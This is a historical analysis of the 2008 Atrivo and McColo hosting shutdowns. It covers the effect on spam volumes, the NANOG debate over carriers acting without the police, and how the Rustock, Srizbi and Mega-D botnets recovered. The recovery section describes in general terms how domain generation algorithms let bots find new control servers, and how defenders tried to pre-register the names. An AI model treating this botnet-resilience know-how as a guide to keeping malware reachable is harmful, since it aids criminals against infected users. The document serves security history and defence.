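Some of Atrivo's address blocks never went offline for long. On 21 September, Ferguson (2008) warned NANOG in *Atrivo/Intercage* that many had already moved, and gave the example of Cernel, a network whose only upstream was Tiscali. Spamhaus listed Cernel among Atrivo's "tentacles", and a poster in the argument that Pedram (2008) tried to close called it "just another of Emil's networks". A block moves when a second autonomous system starts announcing it. The servers can keep their addresses, so bots with those addresses built in find them again without an update. An engineer who watched only Atrivo's autonomous system number, 27595, would have seen the routes disappear and thought the blocks were offline.

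Esthost also came back online, while Atrivo was still looking for a carrier. Its new provider, Petersburg Transit Telecom, connected through North-West Telecom and then RETN to Global Crossing. Global Crossing had refused to take Atrivo back under any circumstance, but it was now carrying traffic for Atrivo's worst customer through three other companies. Donaldson told the press that the campaign had only pushed Esthost further underground, where the police would find it harder to approach. He had just lost a client to that campaign, but Esthost's new route supported his claim.

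Other tenants moved a much shorter distance, to McColo in San Jose. Spamhaus wrote in November, citing investigators, that many of the control servers at McColo had originally been at Atrivo. It didn't say how many had moved or when, so some may have left long before September, during the year in which Atrivo went through ten carriers.

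## McColo is disconnected and spam falls, November 2008

Criminals who moved from Atrivo to McColo in September 2008 lost their connections again less than two months later. McColo had American IP and postal addresses and servers in San Jose, but according to Spamhaus it was controlled from Moscow.

Krebs had spent four months collecting what the security industry knew about McColo. On Monday 10 November he sent the material to the carriers that handled more than 90 per cent of McColo's connection to the wider internet, according to an excerpt from his blog that Ferguson circulated the next evening. HostExploit, which had published the report on Atrivo, also had one on McColo. eWeek reported that HostExploit's researchers predicted that cutting McColo off would roughly halve the world's spam. By Tuesday afternoon Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric had disconnected McColo. *Providers Unplug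 Web Host, Spam Plummets* (Miller, 2008) also reported that they did so after Krebs's inquiries.

McColo's two carriers disconnected it about a day after a reporter wrote to them, whereas Atrivo's opponents had spent more than three weeks pressing its carriers one at a time. Spamhaus and others had been complaining about McColo for years. The carriers probably acted when they did because of publicity, since both knew that the Washington Post was about to run the story. Global Crossing, one of the two, had also dropped Atrivo in August, so it had already decided once that it could do without such a customer.

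Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) reports that a product manager at IronPort, Cisco's email-security company, saw McColo's connection shut down at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time (9:30 p.m. in Britain). Spamhaus dates the shutdown to 12 November, which must be a day late, because engineers were forwarding the news to each other on the evening of the 11th.

Six major botnets lost their control servers, and eWeek names two of them, Rustock and Srizbi. According to Warner (2008), in *Unprecedented Drop in Spam*, a bot that can't find its control server finishes its current mailing, then sits idle and checks from time to time whether the server has come back. On 14 November Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now* (2008) put the number of stranded bots in the tens of thousands. A week later Hines (2008), in *Spam*, reported that the security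 company FireEye had seen more than 450,000 of them trying to reach servers that no longer responded. Such a count grows the longer the monitoring lasts, because people switch their computers off and on.

When McColo came back online for a few hours on 15 November, Spamhaus saw bots controlled from McColo's servers sending spam again. This is strong evidence that the bots had stopped because they had lost contact with those servers.

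### Carriers acting without the police

The morning after the disconnection, Kee Hinckley, who ran a company called Somewhere, started a long argument on NANOG by writing that it looked to him "more like a lost opportunity than a great success".

Hinckley thought the carriers had made it harder to prosecute anyone. Investigators have to trace the money to convict the people behind a botnet, and the carriers had warned those people by disconnecting McColo. If the FBI had already been investigating McColo, it had just lost its target. He wanted the police to make arrests on the same day the carriers cut the connections.

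He also pointed out that more than a million computers were still infected and the people who controlled them were still free. He expected the machines to be spamming again within a week. He asked why nobody had first used the control servers to lock the owners out, by changing the codes that the bots obeyed to random ones. That might have taken a million and a half computers out of the botnets until somebody infected them again. He doubted that so many operations would ever be in one place again.

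Hinckley's forecast of a week was much too pessimistic for most of the spam, as the measurements below show. His idea of locking the owners out was technically sound, but it meant sending commands to strangers' computers. That is a far bigger step than ending a contract, and Hinckley was wary of what it could lead to.

Ferguson told Hinckley not to assume what he didn't know, which hinted that somebody had told the police. He added that McColo's carriers were entirely within their rights to end service if they believed McColo had broken their terms. Another contributor said plainly that people had repeatedly given the police such information. But Nick Newman, a specialist at the National White Collar Crime Center, which supports American police forces, thought that probably nobody had. Spamhaus also suspected that the disconnection had sidelined police inquiries, but conceded that this was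 an assumption. None of them named an investigation that had suffered. The charge is plausible, but nobody in the argument could prove it or rule it out.

Newman also asked, in the argument's most quoted phrase, "How many cops does it take to throw a community lynching?" He was defending the carriers, though the question reads like an accusation. He wrote that American police forces almost never act without a complaint, and that California's attorney general ignored the complaints that the national Internet Crime Complaint Center passed on. He knew of a state police agency where two people did nearly all the computer forensics for the state and needed about six months for each computer.

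He then compared two imaginary cases. In the first, network operators get a criminal host disconnected, and do so again each time it finds a new carrier, until it goes bankrupt within days. In the second, police seize hundreds of terabytes of data and spend five years on them, while the host keeps running from its backups. One person goes to prison for a few years, and the company continues under a new name.

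Newman was surely right about speed. But in his first case he counts the problem as solved once the host is out of business, although the host wasn't sending the spam. Its customers owned the botnets, and Spamhaus reported within days that some of their control servers were already moving to Russia. Newman's ideal was close to Hinckley's. Operators would give the police a finished package of evidence, the police would make arrests, and the carriers would cut the host off soon afterwards.

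Replying to Newman, Jason Ross took the metaphor seriously. He argued that lynchings in the Old West happened because the law was disorganised or ineffective, or because a few people with their own agenda led an angry mob. He thought the first two causes applied to McColo but the third did not. He asked how operators could help the police become good enough that nobody would need to do this again, and doubted there was an adequate answer. Jeff Shultz replied that anyone who tried to strengthen the police online would face many accusations of fascism.

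Others objected to the word "lynching". Jay Hennigan said that a lynching would have meant storming the data centre and setting fire to the servers. He compared the carriers to a bouncer throwing a drug dealer out of a bar, where the other guests care more about getting him out than about whether he goes to jail. Two days later, Frank Bulk said that "lynching" and "vigilante" both imply that the punisher is breaking the law, but as far as anyone knew, the carriers had only applied their contracts.

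This is a good answer to the charge that the carriers acted illegally, but a weaker one to Techdirt's worry that well-meaning people could pick the wrong target or harm bystanders, leaving the injured party with little recourse. A contract between a carrier and a host doesn't protect the host's customers, and it doesn't oblige the carrier to check a reporter's evidence to the standard a court would require.

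McColo might well have survived a prosecution. John Bambenek, a security analyst, asked on the NANOG mailing list what crime it could be charged with, since it seemed only to have hosted the criminals and ignored what they were doing. He noted that a law against hosting malicious tools would also cover the scanning programs that security staff use every day. Someone suggested charging it with aiding and abetting or conspiracy, but admitted that such hosts take care to maintain plausible deniability.

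The public debate was similar. Computerworld's *McColo takedown* reports that supporters of the takedown compared the researchers to a Neighborhood Watch, and said that the police couldn't cope with a global problem and often lacked laws that applied. Even the doubters admitted there might be no other workable option. One doubter, Earl Zmijewski of the routing company Renesys, had asked after Atrivo's disconnection why the police had done nothing. Computerworld reports that he was surprised they hadn't acted against either host, because neither company was "in the middle of nowhere".

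Bambenek was less worried about the police than about researchers who preferred to leave such hosts running and watch them. His essay, DShield's *Thoughts on Security Intelligence*, argues that this lets every new attack succeed at first. By the time defenders have studied the attack and written a filter for it, somebody has lost money, and the attackers then change the attack. He wanted researchers to learn all they could from a place like McColo and then shut it down. The criminals would move, but they would have to pay for the move and for extra security afterwards. He thought that spam would keep growing as long as it was cheap and profitable. By this argument, a disconnection doesn't have to be permanent, as long as it costs the criminals a good deal more than it costs everybody else.

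### Why reports ran from 5 to 90 per cent

Spamhaus collected reports that spam had fallen by anywhere from 5 to 90 per cent. Its own figure was about 60 per cent. It accepted that the fall might vary between providers, but not by that much, and suspected that people were counting spam at different points.

Mail servers that use Spamhaus's blocklists refuse messages from listed addresses as soon as the sender connects, and Spamhaus says this stops most botnet spam at all times. A provider will therefore notice the botnets' disappearance if it counts every attempted delivery, but will hardly notice it if it counts only the messages that get past the blocklist.

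Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that 100 spam messages a day try to reach a mail server, 80 from bots and 20 from other sources. The blocklist stops 95 per cent of the bots' messages and a quarter of the others, so 19 get through, 4 from bots and 15 from other sources. Then the carriers cut off McColo, and 60 of the 80 bot messages stop. Attempted deliveries fall by 60 per cent, from 100 to 40, but the messages that get through fall by only about 16 per cent, from 19 to 16.

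Spamhaus drew a practical conclusion from this. Anyone whose delivered spam had fallen by more than 30 per cent, it advised, should start using a blocklist, because the drop showed how much botnet spam had been reaching them. (Spamhaus has an interest in blocklists, of course, but the reasoning is sound.)

The larger reported falls in spam are closer together than a range of 5 to 90 per cent suggests. Warner found spam down by 65 to 70 per cent the next morning at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which collects it for research. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year based on mail that the company filtered for businesses, puts the fall at 70 per cent. IronPort saw a fall of more than 40 per cent. Warner also took figures from two public charts. The rate at SpamCop, a service that collects spam reports, fell from 30 messages a second to about 8. MX Logic, a filtering company,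 published only spam's share of all email, which fell from 85 to 64.1 per cent.

MX Logic's percentages, like MessageLabs' for September, make the drop in spam volume look small. Spam fell from about 5.7 messages for each ordinary one to about 1.8, a drop of 69 per cent if people sent as much ordinary mail as before.

| Source of the count | What it measured | Fall in spam |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus | Attempted deliveries, before filtering | About 60% |
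| Warner, Birmingham | Spam reaching a research collection | 65–70% |
| Google | Mail filtered for businesses | 70% |
| IronPort, in Computerworld | Spam volume | More than 40% |
| SpamCop, read by Warner | Messages per second | About 73% at first, then at least half |
| MX Logic, read by Warner | Spam as a share of email, here converted to volume | About 69% |

Krebs's announcement said McColo was responsible for more than 75 per cent of the world's spam. If so, spam should have fallen by at least that much as soon as the bots ran out of spam to send. None of these counts shows so large a fall, though a few come fairly close. HostExploit had forecast a fall of one half, which was too low for some places and about right for others.

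Spamhaus's explanation accounts for the low figures but not the highest ones. On 11 November a mail administrator on NANOG reported a fall of 90 per cent, from about 400,000 attempted deliveries a day to under 40,000. But he said the fall began on 5 November, six days before the carriers acted, and that most of the spam that stopped had come from what looked like hacked web servers. Unless he mistyped the date, something other than McColo caused most of the drop he saw. Similar local coincidences probably explain some of the other extreme reports too.

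### One British provider's mail

To test the effect of filtering, Clayton examined a British internet provider's records of incoming mail from 6 October to 24 November 2008. The provider's roughly 150,000 customers were individuals and small and medium-sized businesses. The carriers disconnected McColo on the Tuesday of the sixth week, so he had five full weeks of data from before the disconnection and nearly two from after it.

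The volume of ordinary mail hardly changed, with between 1.1 and 1.6 million messages arriving on most weekdays and about a million fewer at weekends. The fall in spam was therefore not part of a general fall in email. The steady volume of ordinary mail also supports the conversion of MX Logic's percentages above.

After 11 November, spam dropped sharply, stayed low and varied much less from day to day. Until then the volume had swung wildly, which Clayton took as a sign that a few very large senders were behind most of it.

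The provider rejected spam in stages. It refused mail from addresses on Spamhaus's Policy Blocklist, which covers connections, mostly household ones, that should not deliver mail directly. It also used greylisting, which turns away the first message from an unfamiliar sender with a request to try again later. Spam bots usually don't retry, as proper mail servers do. The provider also strictly enforced the technical rules of mail delivery. Mail that passed these checks went to Cloudmark's content filter, which examined the message itself and took substantial resources to run.

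Before the disconnection, the lightweight early checks caught between 32 and 56 per cent of the spam, depending on the day. Afterwards they caught about 43 per cent every day. This is close to the middle of the old range, so for the provider as a whole, the remaining spam was about as easy to reject as before, and more predictable.

The results were more striking for two checks that the provider ran for only some of its customers. One rejected mail sent to addresses that didn't exist. It had turned away 900,000 messages on some days before 11 November, but only about 50,000 a day afterwards, a fall of 94 per cent from the worst days. The botnets at McColo had evidently been working through lists with many dead or guessed addresses, which costs a botnet's owner almost nothing when other people's computers do the sending. An administrator who watched only this check could reasonably have concluded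 that nine-tenths of the spam had gone.

The other check rejected mail from addresses on a blocklist. The provider was adjusting it during the study, so Clayton could use only data from the first half of November. In that period, the number of messages it caught fell proportionately more than spam as a whole. He concluded that blocklists became less useful immediately after McColo was disconnected. The botnets that lost their control servers had the bots that were easiest to recognise.

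Clayton presented these results in July 2009 and, in a blog post summarising them, asked whether disconnecting McColo had removed only the spam that was easy to block. His data suggest that it removed a good deal more, because there was also a fall in the amount of spam that got past the checks that need little computing power and reached the content filter. Customers whose provider filtered well would still have noticed less change than they would have expected from the headlines. Much of the benefit went to the providers, whose machines had fewer messages to refuse.

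### How much of the spam was Srizbi's

The studies discussed so far describe the first few days or weeks. Mori and colleagues collected records from July 2007 to April 2009 and could tell which messages came from Srizbi.

They used four vantage points:

- The University of Wisconsin–Madison, for part of 2008, all of it before the disconnection.
- A medium-sized company in Tokyo, from April to July 2008 and again from the turn of the year to April 2009.
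- One site on a scientific research network, GEMnet2, from August 2008 to April 2009.
- A link across the Pacific between Japan and the United States, where researchers recorded fifteen minutes of traffic every afternoon for almost the entire period.

The Tokyo company's records don't include autumn 2008, so they show spam levels before and after the disconnection but not the drop. The research site's records cover that period, but the site received only about 95,000 spam messages in a month when the company received many millions.

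Srizbi was easy to recognise because it came with its own network software. When two computers open a connection, the first packet carries several technical settings, such as how much data the sender is ready to receive at once. Each operating system has its usual combination, and an earlier researcher named Stern had discovered that no ordinary system used Srizbi's. Mori and colleagues matched these settings to the mail records. In April 2008 the most common Srizbi combination accounted for 7,252,084 spam messages at the Tokyo company and 41 legitimate ones, so the method very rarely mistook an ordinary sender for a bot.

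Srizbi sent between 30 and 45 per cent of the Tokyo company's spam from April to July 2008. In the first three months of 2009, by which time a new version of the bot had replaced the old one, it sent between 2 and 8 per cent. The monthly counts, in millions of messages, show what this did to the total:

| Month | All spam | From Srizbi | From other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | 20.1 | 7.5 | 12.6 |
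| May 2008 | 25.1 | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| June 2008 | 25.1 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| July 2008 | 17.6 | 5.4 | 12.1 |
| January 2009 | 10.9 | 0.6 | 10.3 |
| February 2009 | 11.6 | 1.0 | 10.7 |
| March 2009 | 13.5 | 0.2 | 13.3 |

The company received an average of 22 million spam messages a month in the earlier period and 12 million in the later one, a fall of 45 per cent. The decline in spam from Srizbi accounts for about eight million of the ten million difference. By March 2009 spam from other sources was back to 13.3 million messages a month, almost exactly its average before the disconnection. From then on, the company's spam stayed low only because Srizbi had not recovered.

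Microsoft may share the credit for that with McColo's carriers. In February 2009 it added Srizbi to the removal tool it sends to Windows computers, and the botnet's output, measured at the Tokyo company, fell by about three-quarters between February and March. Mori and colleagues think the update may have held the new version back.

In Wisconsin, Srizbi's share was only 11 to 15 per cent between February and April 2008. In April, the one month that both records cover, it was 15 per cent there and 37 per cent in Tokyo. Mori and colleagues suggest that the share depends on how spammers had gathered each site's email addresses. Two organisations that counted in the same way could therefore see quite different falls, so the range of reports wasn't entirely due to filtering, which was Spamhaus's explanation. Srizbi's share didn't reach half at either site, though people had credited it with the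 capacity to send 60 billion of the world's 100 billion daily spam messages.

Mori and colleagues estimate that spam fell by roughly 40 to 50 per cent at both the company and the research site. The fall lasted at least two months at one and more than six at the other. The research site's spam had almost returned to its old level in April 2009, while the company's was still low in early May, when its network operator last checked. Their monthly totals for the research site suggest a somewhat smaller fall of 31 per cent, from about 95,000 messages in August to 65,000 in December, but by December some of the spammers had had a month to recover.

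### How many computers were infected

Mori and colleagues estimated that 210,000 to 275,000 Srizbi bots were active each day from the overlap between the bots seen at two of these sites, a method borrowed from researchers who had used the overlap between search engines to estimate the size of the web. To illustrate with round numbers of about the right size, suppose that in one day 100,000 infected computers contact the company in Tokyo, 150,000 contact the university in Wisconsin, and 60,000 contact both. Then 40 per cent of the bots seen in Wisconsin are also seen in Tokyo. If the bots choose their targets at random, the ones seen in Wisconsin are a fair sample of the botnet, so about 40 per cent of all the bots must be contacting Tokyo. Since that 40 per cent is 100,000 bots, the whole botnet has about 250,000.

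The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If 75,000 computers had been seen at both sites instead of 60,000, the estimate would drop to 200,000. If Srizbi's customers had sent some bots lists of mainly American addresses and others mainly Japanese ones, the overlap would have been too small and the estimate too high.

Counting computers by their IP addresses also introduces errors. Many internet providers give a household a new address almost every day, so a count over a week would include the same computer several times. To avoid this, Mori and colleagues counted each day separately, from 9 to 29 April 2008, and adjusted for time zones. Their method still counts several infected computers as one when they share an address behind a household or office router.

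Two independent estimates for the same month suggest that the errors weren't enormous. Stern gave a lower bound of 80,000 to 130,000 a day, and SecureWorks estimated 315,000. Disconnecting McColo in California therefore silenced roughly a quarter of a million computers in one botnet without removing the infection from any of them.

In *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues (2009) used a security company's ratings of which addresses send spam to look for the effect at the sources of the spam. The number of active spammers fell, and 87 per cent of the regions that send spam showed some reduction. Such a widespread fall is what one would expect if the carriers had cut off the controllers of bots all over the world, and it would be hard to explain if the spam itself had come from San Jose. Yet the number of addresses the company had identified as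 spammers kept rising throughout, presumably because most addresses stay on such a list once they are on it, while new infections add more.

### Spam returns by March 2009

DiBenedetto and colleagues also found that spam had returned to its former volume. Google, whose filtering service handled mail for more than 50,000 businesses, gave the most detailed dates. On 26 January 2009 it wrote that spam had risen 156 per cent since November and that it expected a full recovery within a few months. If Google measured this rise from the low point after the 70 per cent fall, spam had gone from 30 to about 77 per cent of its old level in eleven weeks.

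In the second half of March 2009, the seven-day average of spam returned to its level from before the disconnection, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). Spam grew by an average of 1.2 per cent a day in the first quarter, compared with 1 per cent a day a year earlier, which was then a record. Growth at that rate implies that spam was between a third and a half of its old level at New Year. Since it had reached 77 per cent of that level by 26 January, much of the recovery must have taken place in the first few weeks of the year.

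Estimates of when spam recovered differed. According to eWEEK, MessageLabs thought that spammers had recovered in February and found that 76 per cent of emails were spam. Computerworld's *spam recovers from knockout blow* (2009) adds that SpamCop's figures had recovered too. These companies all sold or supplied defences against spam and had some reason to stress its return, but data from Mori and colleagues' research site show nearly the same thing.

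Google's figures suggest that the disconnection prevented roughly seven weeks of spam at the old rate. This estimate uses straight lines between the level in November, a plausible level at New Year, 77 per cent in late January and full recovery around 20 March. It assumes that spam would otherwise have held steady, which is reasonable because Google described it as relatively constant in the months before. Even with this fall, an unprotected user would have received about 45,000 spam messages in 2008, up from 36,000 in 2007.

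Spamhaus had also warned that botnet owners who lost their bots would have to infect new computers, so people would receive more mail carrying malicious software. Google's counts give this only weak support. Virus attachments were still scarce in January 2009, then increased ninefold between February and March, as spam was returning to its old level. But they remained far below their peak of the previous summer, when McColo was still online.

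## How the botnets regained their control servers

On Saturday 15 November 2008, four days after its carriers cut it off, McColo came back online. According to Spamhaus, a bandwidth reseller called Giglinx had connected it to the Swedish carrier TeliaSonera (Telia), and had presumably missed the news. Telia had a router in San Jose, where McColo's servers were (Kirk, 2008, *Dodgy ISP McColo briefly comes online, updates botnet*).

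Techdirt's *Spammers Trying To Regain Control Over Cut Off Spam Bots* (2008), citing the Washington Post, attributes the connection to an old agreement between McColo and Telia. Both accounts can be true if McColo had arranged a spare link through the reseller earlier but didn't switch it on until after the cutoff. In that case, nobody at Telia would have had to make a decision about McColo that week. Techdirt also mentions speculation that McColo chose a weekend so that fewer people would notice.

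Ferguson asked about the connection on the NANOG mailing list that evening. Ross Thomas of the security company Sophos wrote to Telia's security department. The department's head replied within hours that Telia had started to disconnect McColo, according to Softpedia's *A few hours of uptime were enough for the online crooks* (2008).

Spamhaus says the connection lasted no more than a few hours, while Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control* quotes a figure of about 12 hours from The Register. The longer figure fits the engineers' messages better. Ferguson still saw McColo in a routing report at 7:22 p.m. Pacific time. Less than two hours later, Chris Lewis of Nortel wrote in the same thread that 12 to 24 hours earlier, Srizbi had briefly returned to perhaps 10 per cent of its former activity. If that activity depended on the Telia link, and the routing report was up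 to date, the link was up for at least ten hours.

### What Rustock gained from the Telia link

During those hours, the antivirus company Trend Micro saw McColo sending as much as 15 megabytes a second to servers in Russia. At that rate, McColo could have sent about 650 gigabytes in twelve hours. Its customers could have carried their data out of the building on disks instead, but they couldn't have reached their bots that way.

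Most Rustock bots had McColo's numerical addresses built in, so they couldn't use a new control server in Russia until a server at one of the old addresses sent them its location. On 15 November the old addresses worked again, and FireEye, the security company that had been counting stranded bots, saw computers infected with Rustock receive an update that directed them to a Russian server.

Each bot had to contact the control server itself, so the update could reach only computers that were on at the time. Softpedia's *Major Botnet Resurrection Partially Prevented* says that many infected computers were off. *McColo Shutdown Strands Tons of Zombies* (Hines, 2008) reports that FireEye thought the update had probably reached thousands of Rustock bots.

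Rustock's spam didn't return at once. Lewis found it still down by well over 95 per cent that weekend. On 21 November, a researcher at the filtering company MessageLabs said in Prince's *Botnet Operators Likely to Change Tactics in Wake of McColo* (2008) that spam volumes were "still way down". Five days later, the same researcher said in Scoop's *Spam Levels Rise Again, Post-McColo* (2008) that Rustock and a smaller botnet, Asprox, were "back with a vengeance" after finding new control servers.

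By 9 December the email-security company Marshal8e6 thought Rustock had gone quiet again after a short comeback. In Computerworld's *Spam levels climb as criminals replace crippled botnets* (2008), Joe Stewart of SecureWorks called the reports that Rustock and Srizbi had revived "mostly untrue". He thought each had a couple of variants with maybe a few thousand bots.

Stewart's figure is close to FireEye's estimate of how many Rustock bots received the update, so the Telia link probably let Rustock's owners recover only a small part of their botnet. Their new server may also have been hard to reach. Within days, several Slashdot readers reported that they could find no route to its address, and some guessed that internet providers were blocking it. The comments are anonymous, but losing the server would help explain why Rustock went quiet again.

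### How Srizbi's bots looked for a new server

Srizbi's owners had prepared to lose their servers, but they had also made the servers easy to cut off. *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009) explains that Srizbi was the software that ran on infected computers as part of Reactor Mailer, a commercial system for sending spam. The company behind the system, Elphisoft, appeared to be McColo's largest customer. It rented at least 25 servers, each of which controlled its own group of bots and presumably served different spammers. All the servers were in one building and one block of 512 addresses, which Stern calls a critical error.

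The bots' software included a domain generation algorithm, a routine that computes fresh domain names where a bot can look for a control server. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The bot tries the control server whose address is in its software. After 11 November, it gets no answer.
2. It takes a fixed "magic number" from its software and a count of days from the computer's clock, and computes a few domain names from them. The names look like random letters, for example "qpqduqud".
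3. It looks up the first name. If nobody has registered that name, or no suitable server answers there, it tries the next.
4. When it has tried them all, it starts again. As the date changes, the algorithm produces new names.
5. If a server gives the reply that the bot expects, the bot obeys it. The server can then send a new version of the software with new fixed addresses.

All bots with the same magic number compute the same domain names on the same day without communicating with each other. Their owner can compute the names too, then register one and point it to a server.

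Such a routine can be simple. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) gives the one used by another botnet, Torpig. It adds and multiplies the numbers of the day, month and year, then uses the remainders after division to choose the letters of a domain name. For 1 February 2009 it produces "phejxcebf", and for the next day "ahjtxeebf". An outsider couldn't guess the second name from the first, but anyone who has the routine can work out both in advance.

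The technique predates 2008. *DGArchive* (Plohmann, 2015) traces it to a virus called Sality, which generated part of a domain name in February 2006. The usual remedy, asking a registrar to suspend a domain name, fails against this technique because the bots move on to the next name on their list.

### FireEye tries to buy the names first

FireEye reverse-engineered Srizbi's software, worked out the algorithm that generated the domain names its bots would try, and began registering those names before the botnet's owners could. As long as FireEye held all of them, the bots couldn't reach their owners.

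In *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* (Keizer, 2008), Fengmin Gong, FireEye's chief security content officer, said the company had registered "a couple hundred" domain names. FireEye then decided that it couldn't afford to continue, and the botnet's owners registered the five names in the next cycle almost immediately.

Accounts differ on how many names the algorithm produced. Softpedia says four a day, which would be 56 in the two weeks after McColo's disconnection. Gong described a three-day cycle, which at five names a cycle would produce about 25 over the same period. FireEye bought far more than either figure. It may have bought names well in advance, but different copies of Srizbi probably also had different magic numbers. Each magic number produces a separate list of names, and FireEye would have had to buy the names on every list.

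Brunner-Williams's message to NANOG, *McColo and SPAM* (2008), put the price of a domain name at about $6 plus small fees. Stone-Gross and colleagues give $5 to $10 a year. FireEye didn't publish what it spent, and Brunner-Williams got no reply when he asked, but these prices allow a rough comparison. The full-year figure assumes that FireEye's 200 names covered two weeks.

| Buyer | Names | Cost at $5 to $10 each |
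|---|---|---|
| Srizbi's owners, for one cycle | 5 | $25–50 |
| FireEye, for about two weeks | 200 | $1,000–2,000 |
| FireEye, for a year at the same rate | About 5,200 | $26,000–52,000 |
| A defender against the later Conficker worm, for a year | 18.25 million | $91.3–182.5 million |

The owners needed only one of the five names, because one working server was enough. In general, if the algorithm produces *n* names per cycle at a price of *p* each, the defender pays *n* × *p* every cycle for as long as the botnet has bots worth recovering, while the owner pays *p* once. Buying all but one of the names gains the defender nothing if the bots keep trying until they reach the last one. Once the owner gets through, the defender's earlier spending is also wasted, because the owner can give the bots a new algorithm or new fixed addresses.

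FireEye's registration fees were small for a company, but they had no end date, and FireEye was paying them on everyone else's behalf. Gong said registering the names was only "a way to buy us time" while somebody cleaned the infected computers. He was discussing with other companies how they might share the cost in future.

Brunner-Williams thought the defender shouldn't have to pay. Registries had recently stopped allowing unlimited free five-day trials of new names because speculators abused them. He suggested that ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, could create a similar free period for defenders who wanted to keep a botnet disconnected. That would remove the botnet owner's price advantage, although somebody would still have to work out the algorithm and register names on time.

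A defender who can imitate the real control server convincingly sometimes needs fewer domain names. Stone-Gross and colleagues did this with Torpig, starting on 25 January 2009. Torpig's bots tried a .com name first, then the same name with .net, then with .biz. The criminals already held the .biz names, but the researchers held the .com and .net names, and their server gave the bots an answer they accepted, so the bots never tried .biz.

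The researchers rented their servers from two hosting companies known for ignoring abuse complaints. They needed this protection, because a complaint got their .com name suspended on 31 January and they relied on the .net name until they recovered it. They lost the botnet on 4 February, when the criminals used a second malicious program on the infected computers to distribute a version with a different algorithm. It is unclear whether Srizbi's bots would also have accepted an imitation control server.

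Botnet operators could also generate too many domain names for defenders to buy. In November 2008, MessageLabs told Prince that it expected operators to rely more on generated names and keep several spare control servers. Newer variants of Conficker, a worm that spread soon afterwards, generated 50,000 names a day. Stone-Gross and colleagues point out that an easy change to the software is enough to produce thousands more names. They wanted registrars to take on more of the work, but thought that most lacked the resources, incentives or culture to do so. Krebs (2009) reported in *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* that companies, academics and internet policy groups were working together against Conficker by February 2009.

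### Thirteen hours in Estonia

Late on Tuesday 25 November, Srizbi's bots reached new control servers, most of them in Estonia, through domain names that the botnet's owners had registered in Russia. The servers immediately sent the bots a new version of their software, with the Estonian servers' addresses built in, and then ordered them to send spam. The first messages were in Russian, and FireEye thought they were a test.

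The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* reports that roughly 100,000 infected computers could connect to the Estonian servers for only about 13 hours. Alex Lanstein of FireEye didn't know how many did, because many were probably switched off.

At least 450,000 computers were infected, so most of the botnet apparently couldn't connect. If copies of Srizbi did have different magic numbers, five domain names would have reached only some of them, which would explain why.

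*Estonian ISP cuts off control servers for Srizbi botnet*, in Computerwoche, reports that the Estonian servers belonged to customers of Starline Web Services, a Tallinn hosting company that hosted four of the domain names. A Slashdot summary by wiedzmin (2008), *Estonian ISP Shuts Srizbi Back Down, For Now*, adds that Linxtelecom, a larger Estonian internet provider, demanded that Starline be removed from the internet. Lanstein told The Register that he wasn't free to describe the details. He believed that the owners would have sent out an English template next if they'd had time. One server in Frankfurt was still controlling some of the bots, and researchers were trying to get it shut down too.

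wiedzmin also wrote that the Telia link had allowed Srizbi's owners to hand control to Estonia. This is almost certainly wrong. FireEye, whose report *Spam levels likely to rise as Srizbi* (2009) reproduces, said that generated names were the main reason the owners regained control, and that Srizbi's address at McColo was still unreachable. The dates support FireEye. On 18 November, three days after the Telia link came up, it announced that more than 450,000 Srizbi bots were still trying to reach their lost servers. The bots connected to Estonia a week later, as soon as FireEye stopped buying names.

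wiedzmin may have confused Srizbi with Rustock, whose owners did use the Telia link to move their bots. Srizbi's owners seem to have got little from it except the brief activity that Lewis saw.

### A different version of Srizbi returns

In the records from the Pacific link, Mori and colleagues distinguished two versions of Srizbi by their network settings. Version 1 had been there since August 2007. Version 2 first appeared in late October 2008, so Srizbi's owners were already introducing it when McColo lost its carriers. Both versions disappeared on 11 November 2008, which suggests that they used the same control servers.

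About two weeks later, only version 2 came back. The timing is consistent with bots reconnecting through the Estonian servers. The absence of version 1 is too, because those servers updated each bot as soon as it connected, and a computer with version 1 would have looked like a version 2 bot from then on.

The researchers identified bots by their connections to mail servers, so they couldn't detect an infected computer that had no mail to send. Version 1 could therefore have disappeared from their data without anyone cleaning those computers. Many were probably still infected and trying to reach a control server. Version 2 remained less widespread than version 1 had been, as one would expect if the botnet's owners recovered only some of their bots.

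Estimates of Srizbi's recovery differ widely. Stern, who worked at IronPort, wrote that it was sending 60 per cent of all spam again by early February 2009. At the Tokyo company that Mori and colleagues studied, its share never rose above 8 per cent in those months. In December 2008, Stewart had seen Srizbi bots looking up unregistered domain names, and thought that the botnet's owners had abandoned some of the bots for business reasons.

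Part of the difference may arise because Stern tracked Srizbi at SpamCop's spam traps, email addresses that exist only to attract spam. In Clayton's data, the botnets at McColo had been sending huge amounts of mail to dead or guessed addresses, and a botnet that does this will hit traps more often than a company's real mailboxes. Stern's figure of 60 per cent therefore probably overstates Srizbi's share of the spam that people received. But the evidence from Tokyo comes from a single company, and Srizbi's share had differed greatly between sites even before the disconnection. Srizbi clearly returned, but it's doubtful that it ever regained its old strength.

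### Mega-D and the spammers' other options

Mega-D recovered more fully than Rustock and, at first, than Srizbi. It was still almost inactive on 16 November, but over the next three weeks its operators set up new control servers and reconnected to their bots. *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* (Hines, 2008) reported that in early December the botnet sent up to 48 per cent of the spam caught in Marshal8e6's traps. Stewart, too, thought it was back at its original strength.

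Mega-D's bots looked up their server by domain name, which probably helped the botnet recover. If the operators still controlled even one name on the bots' short list, they could point it to a new server anywhere. They didn't need McColo's old addresses, as Rustock's operators did, or have to compete with FireEye for new names, as Srizbi's did. A registrar could have stopped them by suspending the names in time. Mega-D kept running until its opponents tried again to shut it down in November 2009.

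Marshal8e6 noticed that Mega-D's operators had changed the bots' software considerably. It now used message templates that the company had previously seen with Rustock. Marshal8e6 thought that Mega-D's operators had copied their rivals, that the two groups were working together, or that the same people ran both botnets.

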